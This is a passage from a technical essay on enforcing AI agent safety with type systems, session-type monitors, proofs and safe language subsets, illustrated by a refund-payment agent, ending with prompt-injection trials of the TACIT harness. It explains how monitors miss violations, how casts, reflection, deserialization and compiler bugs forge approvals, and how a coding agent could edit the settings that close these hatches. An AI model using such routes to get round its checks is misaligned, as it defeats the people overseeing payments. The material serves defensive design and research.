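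Borretti compares several repairs. A language can drop exceptions and return errors as ordinary values, so that the compiler checks the failing path and requires it to consume `p` too. But then integer division and array access also return possible errors, which makes simple arithmetic tedious to write. In PacLang++, an experimental language for processing network packets, an exception carries the unused linear values to the code that catches it, which could then log `p`. PacLang++'s original design fails when different lines throw with different unused values, and Borretti suggests making some of the carried values optional. A third repair is to return to affine types and have the compiler run every outstanding destructor while the exception propagates, as Rust does.

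None of these repairs helps with a program that runs forever. In the forum thread *A Rust Design Pattern for Linear Types*, one participant notes that a program can lose even a linear value by sending it to a thread that loops. Session types also have this problem. Das and Pfenning (2020), in *Session Types with Arithmetic Refinements*, explain that in a language with unrestricted recursion, a type restricts what a process might send but never requires it to send anything. Proof languages such as Rocq avoid this problem by accepting only recursion of a form that must end. Even then, a program may take a year to finish, or a power cut may stop it halfway.

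The shop can often avoid the problem by turning a check that must come after the payment into one that must come before it:

```
fn pay(a: ApprovedRefund, intent: LoggedIntent) -> Receipt
```

Only the audit log can create the `LoggedIntent` that a payment requires, so no payment happens without a log entry. The entry records only the intention to pay, so a separate job has to look for intentions with no recorded outcome. An audit that compares the approved amount with the amount the bank sent still has to run after the payment.

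### Rules that count or compare

Suppose the agent pays a batch of refunds and the auditor then sends one report per payment. An ordinary session type can enforce this only if the number of payments has an upper limit, such as three, so that the type can list every case. *The Different Shades of Infinite Session Types* (Gay, Poças and Vasconcelos, 2022) proves that ordinary recursive session types match finite-state automata, which have a fixed number of states and therefore cannot store an arbitrarily large count.

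Context-free session types can express the rule. This is the auditor's end of the conversation:

```
Batch = &{ pay : Batch ; !Audit,   close : skip }
```

The semicolon means "and then", and `skip` means nothing is left to do. Each `pay` starts the batch again and leaves one `!Audit` to send later. After two payments and a `close`, what remains is `skip ; !Audit ; !Audit`, so the auditor must send exactly two reports. Ordinary session types do not allow this, because they let a type refer to itself only as the last step, and here `!Audit` follows `Batch`.

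The extra expressiveness of context-free session types makes type equality harder to check. A type checker must often decide whether a channel's type and the type a function expects describe the same conversation, even when they are written differently. *Polymorphic Lambda Calculus with Context-Free Session Types* (2021) shows that this is decidable for context-free types by translating each type into a simple process and checking whether the two processes can match each other step for step. *Higher-order Context-free Session Types in System F* (2022) recounts that a practical algorithm appeared only some years after the first proof of decidability. *System $F^\mu_\omega$ with Context-free Session Types* (2023) gives up some forms of recursion to get an algorithm that performs well.

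Gay and colleagues set out how the cost rises with what the types can express. The refund rules in this table illustrate their classes:

| Class of session type | A refund rule it can express | Deciding whether two types are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recursive | Each payment gets its audit before the next payment | Polynomial time |
| One counter | Any number of payments, then the same number of audits | Polynomial time |
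| Context-free | A refund splits into two parts, each of which may split again | Decidable |
| Pushdown | Outstanding messages, some to send and some to receive, settled last one first | Decidable |
| Two counters | Separate running counts for refunds and vouchers, each tested against zero | Undecidable |

A type with a single number attached can thus express the batch rule more simply than the context-free type can. But with a second independent number, no algorithm can always decide whether two such types are equal.

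Other rules compare data, for example that a refund may not exceed the purchase price. For these the type has to mention values. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, and Fonseca, in *AeonBox*, uses a decidable form called liquid types. In the notation of his language Aeon, the payment function could look like this:

```
def pay (price:Int) (amount:Int | amount <= price) : Receipt
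```

If the amount comes from the agent, the call `pay price amount` does not compile, because nothing is known about `amount`. It does compile in the first branch of `if amount <= price then ... else ...`, where the condition is known to be true. An automatic solver finds the proof, so the programmer writes the conditions but no proofs. But the conditions must stay within a logic that the solver can decide. Lean allows much richer conditions, but Fonseca notes that the programmer or the agent then has to write the proofs, which takes time or tokens.

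AeonBox, an agent harness for GitHub, combines refinements with a linear value. The agent's program holds a "session", and reading a private repository uses up the old session and returns one that the type marks as tainted. Opening a public issue requires an untainted session. Because the session is linear, the program cannot go back to the earlier, untainted one. A shop handling refunds could use the same technique to record that a conversation has included a disputed charge and to prevent any automatic payment from then on. The conditions are only as reliable as the underlying Python functions, whose types Aeon assumes are correct.

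Attaching arithmetic to a whole conversation costs more. Here an agent has an allowance of `n` refunds:

```
Agent[n] = ⊕{ refund : assert(n > 0). !Order. Agent[n − 1],   stop : end }
```

The agent's program can select `refund` only if it can show that `n` is above zero, and the allowance then falls by one. Das and Pfenning designed types of this kind and found, to their surprise, that type equality is undecidable, although the arithmetic alone is decidable. Their proof uses a two-counter machine, an imaginary computer that can simulate any program. Its only operations on a counter are to add one, or to test for zero and subtract one if the counter isn't zero. Das and Pfenning translate the machine's instructions into two families of types that differ only in what happens after the instruction "halt". Corresponding types from the two families are equal exactly when the machine never halts,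 so an algorithm for type equality would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. The proof needs only conditions as simple as `n = 0` and `n > 0`.

The language Rast uses an algorithm that never declares unequal types equal but sometimes fails to recognise equal ones. When it fails, the programmer can supply the missing equation by hand. Rast's designers report that this works well in practice. A type system can avoid the problem by attaching conditions only to the data in each message, as the earlier system LiquidPi does. Subtyping then stays decidable and, under reasonable assumptions, the compiler can even infer the types. Such a system can express a limit on the size of each refund, but not the shrinking allowance.

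### Approvals that outlive their reasons

*Can Rust Make Unsafe AI Agent Actions Unrepresentable?* acknowledges a limit of its own design: the compiler can enforce that a value went through the required step, but not that the reasons for letting it through still hold. The paper uses a case similar to this one. Alice approves a refund on Monday and leaves the company on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the program calls `pay` with Monday's `ApprovedRefund`, and the call compiles and runs.

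One could see this as aliasing on a larger scale. Inside a program, ownership rules stop code from changing a refund through a second name. But Alice's authority is an entry in a staff directory that the personnel department can change at any time, and the refund program's types don't control that department's software. They don't control the customer's account either, which may since have received the money through the bank's own dispute procedure.

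Payment therefore needs a fresh test at run time:

```
pub fn pay(a: ApprovedRefund, staff: &Directory) -> Result<Receipt, Lapsed> {
    if !staff.may_approve(a.approver) { return Err(Lapsed); }
    ...
}
```

Types can still make the test unavoidable by allowing payment only through a function that requires it. They can also confine the approval to the block of code that requested it, so that it can't be stored for later. However, a lifetime in Rust is a region of the program, not a length of time. If that block waits all weekend for an answer from the bank, the approval is still valid on Monday. The directory can also change in the short time between the test and the payment, and the payment can still go through unless both steps belong to a single transaction that fails if the directory changes.

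Crashes can also break single use. A linear value exists only while the program runs, so a shop that wants approvals to survive a restart has to save them. Suppose the program sends the payment to the bank and crashes before recording the payment. After the restart, it finds the approval still marked unpaid in the database, rebuilds the `ApprovedRefund` and pays again, even though each run uses its value only once, as the types require. The usual fix is to give every approval a unique number and have the bank reject any number it has already processed, so the guarantee comes from the bank instead of the compiler.

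### Checks that test nothing

All the encodings assume that `approve` does its job. This version does not:

```
pub fn approve(r: ProposedRefund) -> Result<ApprovedRefund, Refused> {
    Ok(ApprovedRefund { refund: r })
}
```

An `approve` that checks nothing and always returns success still compiles, because the `Result` type allows a refusal but doesn't require one ever to occur. Every program that used the real `approve` still type-checks with this one, and `pay` still requires an `ApprovedRefund`. The theorems still hold too, because they establish only that `approve` returned success, not why. Empty checks can be written without malice. In the essay about agent memory, the first example of a validating function consists of the word `true` and three comments describing the tests that belong there. That example is a placeholder in an article, but real projects also contain placeholders.

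According to the University of Washington summary, no ordinary type system can help, because a compiler cannot detect that the programmer reversed two branches or added instead of subtracting unless it has a full specification of what the program should do.

Supporters of formal verification reply that one can write that specification, and that it can itself be a type. In Lean, the part of the approval that concerns the price looks like this:

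```
def approve (r : Refund) : Option { a : Refund // a.amount ≤ a.price } :=
  if h : r.amount ≤ r.price then some ⟨r, h⟩ else none
```

The return type means that the function returns either nothing or a refund paired with a proof that the refund's amount does not exceed its price. In the first branch, `h` is that proof. If someone empties the check by deleting the test and always returning `r`, there is no `h` to put in the pair, and the function fails to compile with a type error.

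But the specification requires only that the returned refund be within its price, not that it be the refund the agent submitted. A function that ignores its argument and always returns a $0 refund on a $0 purchase satisfies the type. Adding `a = r` to the condition fixes this, but someone has to notice the problem first. No such condition can guarantee that Alice read the refund before signing it, although a proof can establish that `approve` verified her digital signature on this refund and this amount.

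The traditional objection to this approach was that experts take too long to write the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change that. It doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, he argued, because a small, verified proof checker rejects every invalid proof. Results from 2026 support this argument. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a program verification benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar per theorem. The benchmark's creators had found that writing proofs was the main obstacle for the best models. A run that tried a cheaper model first proved the whole benchmark for a third of the recorded cost.

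Verifying code from outside benchmarks costs more, though it is still cheap by earlier standards. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a few dollars per line of Rust, varying widely with the algorithm and the model. Its hardest proofs would each have taken a person hours and hundreds of lines of Lean. At a few dollars per line, a forty-line `approve` would cost around a hundred dollars, and refund rules are probably simpler than cryptography. Prices are still falling. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) divided the work among specialised agents and cut the cost by up to 30.9% against the strongest rival method, on problems that both solved.

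Getting the statement right has not become easier in the same way. The VeriContest work took its specifications from the benchmark, which leaves open how well the method would work on customers' code, where someone has to write them from scratch. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library of AI-assisted proofs from economics and computer science, contained 986,391 lines of Lean in July 2026. All of it compiled, but people had only sparsely checked whether the theorems matched the papers they came from, and the project describes this human check as the step that takes the most effort. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* is more encouraging. Verifying the mathematics behind a design called VEIL took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it, and exposed a bug. The team also found that a mistake in the definitions it trusted had weakened one theorem. It found most such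 problems only after building a tool to help people review the statements.

For the refund shop, a proof that is practical to write can rule out an `approve` that ignores the price. Somebody still has to check that the condition matches the shop's actual policy. That is easier than reading the whole program, because the condition is a few lines long and the compiler guarantees that the rest agrees with it.

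### The model's side of the conversation

When the agent in the refund session is a language model, a type checker has no program text to check on the agent's side. The model's messages can still pass through a monitor, a runtime gate on the channel that compares each message with the session type.

Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021), in *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice (Extended Version)*, worked out the theory for a party whose code nobody can inspect. They generate a monitor from the session type. Where the type has a send, the monitor waits for a message, checks that the type allows its label and that its content has the right basic type, and then passes it on. Where the type has a receive, it does the same for messages coming the other way. In the refund example, the monitor would forward a proposal to the approver, return the answer, and accept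 an order only after an approval. If the agent sends its order first, the label does not match, so the monitor records a violation by the agent and ends the session without passing the order to the program that pays.

They considered an alternative in which the payment server receives messages directly and reports them to a passive monitor. This avoids delaying every message and keeps the server working if the monitor crashes. They rejected it because it exposes the server to whatever the untrusted party sends. Rejecting it seems right for payments too, since a report that arrives after a transfer is too late to prevent it.

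Bartolo Burlò and colleagues prove that their monitors are sound, meaning that any program a monitor blames really does violate its session type. For type checkers, "sound" instead means that the checker misses no violations. The paper calls that property completeness and proves that, for any conversation with at least one message, no monitor of this kind can be both sound and complete. Their monitors can therefore miss violations that a sound type checker would catch.

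The first half of the proof considers an agent that stops before making its proposal. This violates the type, which requires a proposal, but the monitor observes only silence, as it would with a correct agent that has not yet spoken. A monitor that flags the first agent will therefore also flag the second. A time limit does not solve this, because a correct agent may be slow. The second half considers a program that can handle an approval but has no branch for a refusal. As long as the approver keeps approving, the program's messages match those of a correct program.

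Most failures that a monitor misses don't cost the shop money. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues examine every way an ill-typed program can fail under their monitor, and in each case the program either sends a wrong message, which the monitor stops, or gets stuck. An unapproved payment is a wrong message, so the monitor stops it. If the program gets stuck before sending an audit report, the monitor can only wait. Monitors, like affine types, can therefore prevent a step from happening before the steps it depends on, but they can't guarantee that a required step eventually happens.

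The theory has to be adapted slightly for language models. Ending the session after one bad message makes sense for a faulty program, but a language model can often correct itself, so Sikaroudi's Concordat returns an error and lets the model try again. The theory also assumes that messages arrive reliably and that the monitor observes all of them, so an agent with a second route to the bank can bypass the monitor.

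Monitors can easily test some conditions on the content of messages that are hard for type checkers to handle. Whether two types with arithmetic are equal may be undecidable, but checking that the amount in an actual order is at most $50 takes a single comparison. Bartolo Burlò and colleagues let a designer add such conditions to a session type, where the type checker ignores them and the monitor tests them. Their tool, STMonitor, turns the session type into a Scala program that can run in front of software written in any language, and they measured only limited overheads.

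Many harnesses mix typed and untyped code, so the boundary between the two lies inside the software itself. Gradual typing gives a dynamic type to values the compiler knows nothing about and tests them at run time wherever they enter typed code. A model's reply would arrive with the dynamic type and would have to pass a test to become a `Proposal`. *Combining behavioural types with security analysis* (2015) describes the blame theorem, the main theorem of the field, as marking the line between code covered by a proof and code covered only by run-time tests. If a test at the boundary fails, the fault lies on the dynamic side.

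Single use is hard to enforce when some code is untyped, because untyped code can copy anything. *Gradual Session Types* (2018) puts each linear value into a cell before handing it to untyped code, and discards the cell after its first use. If an untyped part of the harness keeps a copy of an approval and tries to use it again, the result is a run-time error instead of a second payment. The design has proofs of type safety and correct blame, but it lacks the gradual guarantee, which says that making types less precise never changes what a working program does. A team that loosens a type in its refund code therefore has to test the program again, even if it changed nothing else.

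## Language documentation and bug reports: the escape hatches

The theorems about GV and its relatives hold for small languages without escape hatches, but shops write refund software in larger languages that have several. Each hatch removes a particular part of the guarantee, so a team can work out which ones it has to close.

### What each hatch removes

An unchecked cast makes the compiler treat a value as having a type it may not have, so a programmer can use one to forge an approval. How easy this is depends on the encoding. Java and Scala test casts between classes at run time, so casting a `ProposedRefund` to an `ApprovedRefund` raises an exception before `pay` starts. But neither language keeps type parameters at run time, so a cast from `Refund<Proposed>` to `Refund<Approved>` succeeds. In these languages a separate class for each state is safer than a typestate parameter. Haskell's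 ordinary library function `coerce` can likewise turn a `Refund` marked `Proposed` into one marked `Approved`, unless the module includes a line that forbids it.

Reflection lets a running program inspect and change its own objects, including their private fields. A program can use it to call a private constructor or to change the amount of an already approved refund. Languages keep reflection because many frameworks need it, for example to fill objects with data from a database.

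Rust's `unsafe` keyword marks code that may use raw pointers and call functions written in other languages, neither of which the compiler can check. Such code can break memory safety. *Memory Errors and Memory Safety* (van Oorschot, 2023) describes memory safety, at its most basic level, as protection against spatial errors, which use memory outside an object, and temporal errors, which use memory after the program has freed it. Without memory safety, a program can forge or copy an approval, so the type system can no longer guarantee that each approval is used only once. Odersky and colleagues therefore list memory safety as a precondition for capabilities.

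Foreign code can also bypass the approval, because a C library can open its own connection to the bank. Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` has a comparable effect, because it performs input or output inside an expression whose type indicates that it performs none.

Suppression comments remove only the error message. If a TypeScript programmer writes `@ts-ignore` above `pay(proposed)`, or a Python programmer writes `# type: ignore` beside it, the type checker doesn't report the error and the program still makes the payment. By default, TypeScript's compiler produces runnable JavaScript even when it reports errors, and Node.js can run TypeScript files by stripping out the types without checking them. Anyone who relies on TypeScript therefore needs a build that stops at the first type error. Rust has no comment or annotation that suppresses a type error.

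Types also disappear when data leaves the process. A program that saves an approved refund, or sends it to another service, turns it into text or bytes, and the receiving program has to rebuild the typed value. Rust programmers usually generate the code for this with a library named Serde:

```
#[derive(Deserialize)]
pub struct ApprovedRefund { refund: ProposedRefund }
```

The first line generates code inside the `refunds` module, where the private field is accessible. Any program can then turn suitable text into an `ApprovedRefund` without a cast, an `unsafe` block or an approval. A safer design reads the text into an ordinary record and checks where it came from:

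```
pub fn restore(s: StoredApproval) -> Result<ApprovedRefund, BadSignature>
```

Here the approval service signs each record, and `restore` verifies the signature. The verification key belongs inside the module, because a caller that could choose the key could sign its own approvals. A copied record still has a valid signature, so the bank must keep rejecting approval numbers it has already processed.

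Proof languages have axioms, statements the checker accepts without proof. Lean also accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof and issues a warning. A programmer could use `sorry` to keep the Lean version of `approve` compiling after deleting its price test. One false axiom makes every statement provable, so it matters even in an indirect dependency. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a result depends on, and a build can reject any that the team has not agreed to.

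### Six languages compared

| Language | Main hatches | Effect on a witness value | Can a team switch them off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | `unsafe` blocks, foreign code | Forges or copies it | Yes, package by package, but libraries keep theirs |
| Java | Reflection, native code, `sun.misc.Unsafe` | Forges it or changes its contents | Largely, for code in modules |
| Scala | Unchecked casts, reflection | Relabels its state, or forges it | Yes, in the experimental safe mode |
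| Haskell | `unsafeCoerce`, `unsafePerformIO` | Forges it, or performs the payment without it | Yes, in Safe Haskell |
| TypeScript | `any`, type assertions, suppression comments | Lets any object pass for it | Only partly in the compiler; a linter can ban the rest |
| Python | `Any`, `cast`, suppression comments, reflection | Lets any object pass for it | Partly in the type checker, but not at run time |

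A linter is a separate program that searches source code for forbidden patterns. Python has the weakest protection because its interpreter ignores type annotations and privacy is only a naming convention. A Python team can still build a sound gate, but the gate has to check the refund at run time.

Some ordinary values get past a type without an escape hatch. In Java, and in Scala by default, `null` belongs to every class, so `pay(null)` compiles. This does little harm if `pay` reads the refund from its argument, because reading from `null` raises an exception. But if the approval is a bare token that `pay` never reads, the payment goes ahead. Haskell's equivalent is `undefined`, which has every type and causes an error when evaluated. Haskell evaluates an argument only when the program needs its value, so a `pay` that ignores its token never triggers the error. Putting the refund inside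 the approval, which already stops a program from swapping amounts, also prevents these payments in all three languages.

### How safe subsets work

A safe subset of a language allows escape hatches only in code that somebody has reviewed. Safe Haskell, which programmers select with a compiler flag, classifies modules as safe, trustworthy or unsafe. A safe module may import only safe and trustworthy modules, so it cannot import `unsafeCoerce` or `unsafePerformIO`. A trustworthy module may use both internally, and its author vouches that callers cannot misuse them. Another option lets whoever compiles the program choose which packages' authors to trust.

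Safe Haskell still permits ordinary input and output, so a safe program can contact the bank directly. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) closes that route with a second type. The paper's example agent compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Each entry is a witness value with a hidden constructor. The agent's whole program must also have the type `BibIO ()`, which allows three operations: searching DBLP, fetching an entry and appending it to the file. Haskell's general function for writing files has a different effect type, so a program that uses it to write an invented entry fails to type-check. A refund shop could define a `RefundIO` that allows only `verify`, `propose`, `approve` and `pay`.

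A Rust package, or crate, can forbid unsafe code with the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`. The ban does not cover the libraries the crate calls, and it restricts memory operations rather than effects, so safe Rust can still open a connection to the bank. Hassnain and Stanford (2024) show that programs without unsafe code can also violate memory safety through file access, operating system commands, compiler bugs, or configuration changed at build time or through environment variables. A compiler setting outside the source file can also disable `forbid` itself.

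Over several releases, Java's developers have tightened the language under the name "integrity by default", which means that code may not access another module's internals unless the person running the application permits it. Java 9 introduced modules, and Java 17 closed the platform's internals to reflection. Java 24 began to warn about native code that runs without permission, and Java 26 about reflection that changes final fields, which are meant never to change after construction. An approved amount would normally be in such a field. The protection applies to a shop's own classes only if the shop puts them in a named module and does not open that module to reflection, which database frameworks often need. Command-line options can also reopen a module, so the launch script becomes part of the trusted code.

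Scala 3's safe mode is the strictest of these subsets, because Odersky and colleagues designed it for code from an untrusted agent. They impose six restrictions, shown here with what each would prevent in a refund program:

| Restriction in safe mode | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No unchecked casts or pattern matches | Relabelling a proposed refund as approved |
| Nothing from the module `caps.unsafe` | Removing a capability from a type that should list it |
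| No `@unchecked` annotations | Silencing the compiler about a match it cannot verify |
| No reflection at run time | Calling the approval's private constructor |
| Capture checking and explicit nulls switched on, with all mutation tracked | Hiding a bank connection inside a harmless-looking function, or passing `null` as an approval |
| Only global objects and functions that are themselves safe | Calling a library that opens its own connection |

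With capture checking, a value's type records which capabilities the value can use. None of the six restrictions limits an approval to one use, so a program could still pass an ordinary witness value to `pay` twice. The shop would have to catch the second payment at run time.

Safe mode also trusts a good deal of code. The compiler assumes that most of the `scala` package is safe, but not the global print functions. Library authors can mark a module `@assumeSafe` if its unsafe features have no visible effect, as with a cache that stores earlier results in an untracked table. The compiler doesn't check this, and Odersky and colleagues leave the proof to the programmer. Safe mode also restricts only global objects, so if the harness passes the agent a general-purpose network connection as a parameter, the agent can use it.

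### Hatches nobody intended

Bugs in trusted code can work like escape hatches. The best evidence comes from Rust, whose developers count a safe function as defective if any program without unsafe code could use it to cause undefined behaviour, even if no such program exists. Once undefined behaviour occurs, there are no guarantees about what the program does.

Such defects could occur in many places. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, the library contains about 7,500 unsafe functions and another 3,000 safe ones that use unsafe code internally. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory safety bugs there with an AI-powered scanner named Hyenas. Some let safe code trigger undefined behaviour. Bae traces the bugs to three patterns of misplaced trust, and a refund module could repeat each pattern without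 any unsafe code.

One pattern is trusting code not to panic. A panic, which is how Rust abandons a computation after an error, can interrupt a function while its data is half updated. If `pay` panics after sending the money but before recording the payment, the payment goes unrecorded, just as it would after a crash at that point.

A module's guarantees can also fail if it trusts implementations that its user provides. A sorting function, for instance, may assume that the caller's comparison is consistent. In the refund module, `approve` might accept any object that implements the `Approver` interface. The agent's program could then supply an approver that approves every request, and the program would still type-check. To prevent this, the module has to restrict who may implement `Approver`.

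Bae's remaining pattern is trusting the underlying system, for example when a library relies on the operating system to always return a sensible length. A refund module follows the same pattern if it treats the bank's reply as proof that the money moved.

*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026) examines crates that wrap C or C++ libraries in a safe interface. Programmers who write these bindings have to express the library's rules in Rust's types, such as which call frees an object or which handle only one thread may use. Writing a typed refund interface over a bank's software is the same kind of work, so the study gives some indication of how often capable programmers get it wrong.

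In a controlled experiment, Momeu and Sen had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, run 24 audits of the crate git2 under varying instructions. The agents read the Rust and C code for defects and could write and run programs to demonstrate them. They filed 838 findings covering 116 distinct defects, 36 of them undefined behaviour. A judge model rated only one finding false, but no person graded the findings, and the judge comes from the same company as one of the auditing models. Reruns of the agents' programs are more persuasive. In a random sample of 50 findings, 33 came with a runnable program, and 31 of those fully reproduced the stored result.

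A wider audit of 16 popular crates confirmed 284 defects. Of these, 225 were cases of undefined behaviour, 36 were unsafe functions whose documented conditions were insufficient, and 23 were differences in behaviour from the wrapped library. Fifteen of the 16 crates had at least one case of undefined behaviour, and in 202 of the 225 cases the demonstration contained no unsafe code. Momeu and Sen reported 83 defects, of which maintainers have fixed 26 and rejected none. The median audit cost $44. One audit of the Linux kernel's Rust interfaces found 15 more defects in less than two hours.

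The C library underlying the git2 crate does not let several threads use an object at once. The crate's types enforced this rule for repositories, but one bug allowed a program to move a diff, which contains a pointer to its repository, to another thread. The equivalent mistake in the refund shop would be to guard `pay` carefully and then export another object that contains the bank connection.

An approval enforced by types depends on the compiler keeping those types distinct, but the compiler has bugs too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find code that breaks its own implicit rules. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found several dozen type-safety problems when asked to prove that safe Rust is type-safe. One counterexample takes five lines, and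 the fault behind it dates from April 2019. Anthropic regards these problems as bugs, not vulnerabilities in the usual sense, but warns that this one could introduce type confusion, in which a program treats a value of one type as another.

Faisal adds that Rust's maintainers count about 178 similar problems still open. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* explains that simple fixes would also break some patterns in safe Rust code. One open problem lets subtyping affect which implementation the compiler selects. This breaks library abstractions such as `Pin`, a type that keeps a value at a fixed place in memory, and witness values are also library abstractions.

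These bugs are a small risk in ordinary development. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) points out that undefined behaviour in Rust requires the `unsafe` keyword in the vast majority of cases. When somebody reported an 11-year-old compiler bug in October 2026, the Rust project noted that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code (Owen, 2026, *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means*). Momeu and Sen likewise stress that most of their bugs appear only if a program misuses an interface in a specific way.

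Verification reduces the amount of code that must be trusted, but much remains unverified. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* counts 725 hand-written test harnesses for the model checker Kani, and more than 50 proofs in another tool, VeriFast, from the contest's first year. These are few compared with the roughly 10,500 functions that are unsafe or use unsafe code. Proof languages also run on unverified software. The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, fed test inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the verified code runs on.

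### The hatches that matter in each setting

If the agent submits a program, the harness's developers choose the language, the compiler flags and the libraries, so they can close the documented escape hatches before the agent writes anything. Bugs in trusted code then become the main concern. They matter even though exploiting them takes deliberately malicious code, because TACIT treats the model as a possible attacker. Current models can find such bugs. Both of Momeu and Sen's models discovered previously unreported undefined behaviour when told only to look for defects. Faisal reports that Anthropic found more than 100 soundness bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them, much as a harness type-checks an agent's code.

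An agent that finds a bug must still do more work to turn it into a payment, and a second barrier makes that harder. The harness can run the agent's program in a separate process without the bank's credentials, while a payment service verifies the signature on each approval. The agent then gains nothing by forging an `ApprovedRefund` inside its own process. Zhou and colleagues also see types and operating-system sandboxes as complementary. A sandbox confines a process to fixed directories, while a program can pass capabilities on and narrow them as it runs.

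An agent that emits tool calls writes no code, so it cannot use a cast or an `unsafe` block. The main escape hatch is the process boundary, where the tool call arrives as text. In TypeScript, `JSON.parse` returns `any`, so a harness that passes its result straight to `pay` compiles without a cast or a comment. Adding an `approved` argument to the tool doesn't help, because the model can fill in "true". A safer harness keeps the `ApprovedRefund` in its own memory and gives the model only a reference number. If the model invents a number, the lookup fails, and if it sends the number of another approved refund, the harness pays what a person approved for that refund.

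A coding agent can use every escape hatch and can also edit the settings that close them. It can delete the line that forbids unsafe code, relax a linter rule or open a Java module to reflection. The build server should therefore take those settings from a copy that the agent cannot edit. A text search of each proposed change will find new casts, `unsafe` blocks and suppression comments. It is much less useful for catching the `Deserialize` line on `ApprovedRefund`, because the same line is routine on hundreds of other types, and only a reviewer who knows what an approval means would object to it there.

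## Experiments with agents that submit type-checked programs

Closing a language's escape hatches is worthwhile only if language models can still do useful work in the restricted language. Researchers have tested this with three harnesses that type-check the agent's program before running it. TACIT and LACUNA come from EPFL in Lausanne and share several authors, while ELBA comes from the University of California San Diego.

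All three run roughly the same loop. The harness gives the model a task and a list of typed functions. The model writes a program, and the harness runs it only if it compiles. Otherwise the model gets the compiler's error and tries again. After a successful run, the model can use the output to write its next program.

The check covers only what passes through this loop. TACIT connects to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to give agents tools, so it works with existing agents such as Claude Code. But an agent that also had an ordinary command line could use it to contact the bank. To prevent this, the shop would have to make TACIT the agent's only tool, as Odersky and colleagues did in their customer-service tests.

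### How TACIT keeps a secret inside a type

TACIT lets an agent work with confidential documents without revealing their text to the company that hosts the model. It relies on capture checking, which records in a value's type the capabilities that the value can use. For example, a function that takes text and writes it to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The braces hold the capture set, here just `f`. A function of type `String -> String` has an empty capture set, so it cannot write to a file, send a message or print.

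Confidential text reaches the agent's program in a wrapper:

```
class Classified[T] {
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
}
```

The agent's program can transform the text only through `map`, which accepts only functions with an empty capture set and wraps the result again. The call `secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)` compiles. A function that also writes the text to an output file `out` has the type `String ->{out} String`, so passing it to `map` is a type error. If the program prints a classified value, the agent sees asterisks, while the user's terminal shows the text. To summarise a document, the program passes it to a second, trusted model running locally, whose answer is also classified.

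Capture sets also limit how long a capability lasts. A program gets access to files by calling `requestFileSystem("/data")` with a block of code, and the capability `fs` exists only inside that block. The block's result type cannot mention `fs`, so the compiler rejects a program that returns a function for reading files later. TACIT still checks at run time that each path lies inside `/data`, because the program may compute the path as it runs.

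### What the TACIT tests measured

The main threat in these tests is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Odersky and colleagues built a sample software project with a directory of secrets, wrote 12 ordinary tasks and combined each with 10 injection attacks. Another 11 prompts asked for the secrets outright or impersonated someone with authority, such as a system administrator. Each model went through all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` and once with the secrets as plain text. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

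| Model | Trials | Leaks with `Classified` | Leaks without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious prompts | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious prompts | 0 | 8 |

Both models were secure in 100% of trials with types, compared with 98.5% for Sonnet and 91.6% for MiniMax without them. The difference between Sonnet's two leaks and none could easily be chance, but MiniMax's eleven leaks are hard to explain that way. On their own, 131 trials without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of about 2%. The type system is a stronger reason to expect no leaks, and the trials mainly test whether TACIT implements it properly.

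The test also favours the defence, because it measures the kind of leak that `Classified` rules out. Some attacks supplied ready-made Scala code for reading the secret files, but none exploited a compiler bug, which a capable attacker would probably try next.

The agents still completed most ordinary tasks when they used the wrapper. On the 120 trials with these tasks, Sonnet succeeded in 99.2% with types and 83.3% without, and MiniMax succeeded in 90.0% with types and 88.3% without. Sonnet's large gain is weak evidence that types help, because Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup contributed to it. Without types, Sonnet often ran out of time or turns, and it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

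They also ported the four standard domains of AgentDojo to TACIT and ran about 950 injection trials with each of two models. AgentDojo's scoring program counted one attack as successful. The user had asked for hotel A, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in A's reviews. The agent booked hotel A but quoted the reviews to the user, so the program found hotel B's name in the answer. No secret leaked, because the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. The policy also allows misleading reviews, and no type in TACIT would block them.

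In CaMeL, an earlier defence, one model plans and writes code without seeing untrusted data, and a second model reads that data without access to tools. TACIT and CaMeL completed very different shares of AgentDojo tasks in some tests, although Odersky and colleagues describe the shares as comparable. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With gemini-2.5-pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%.

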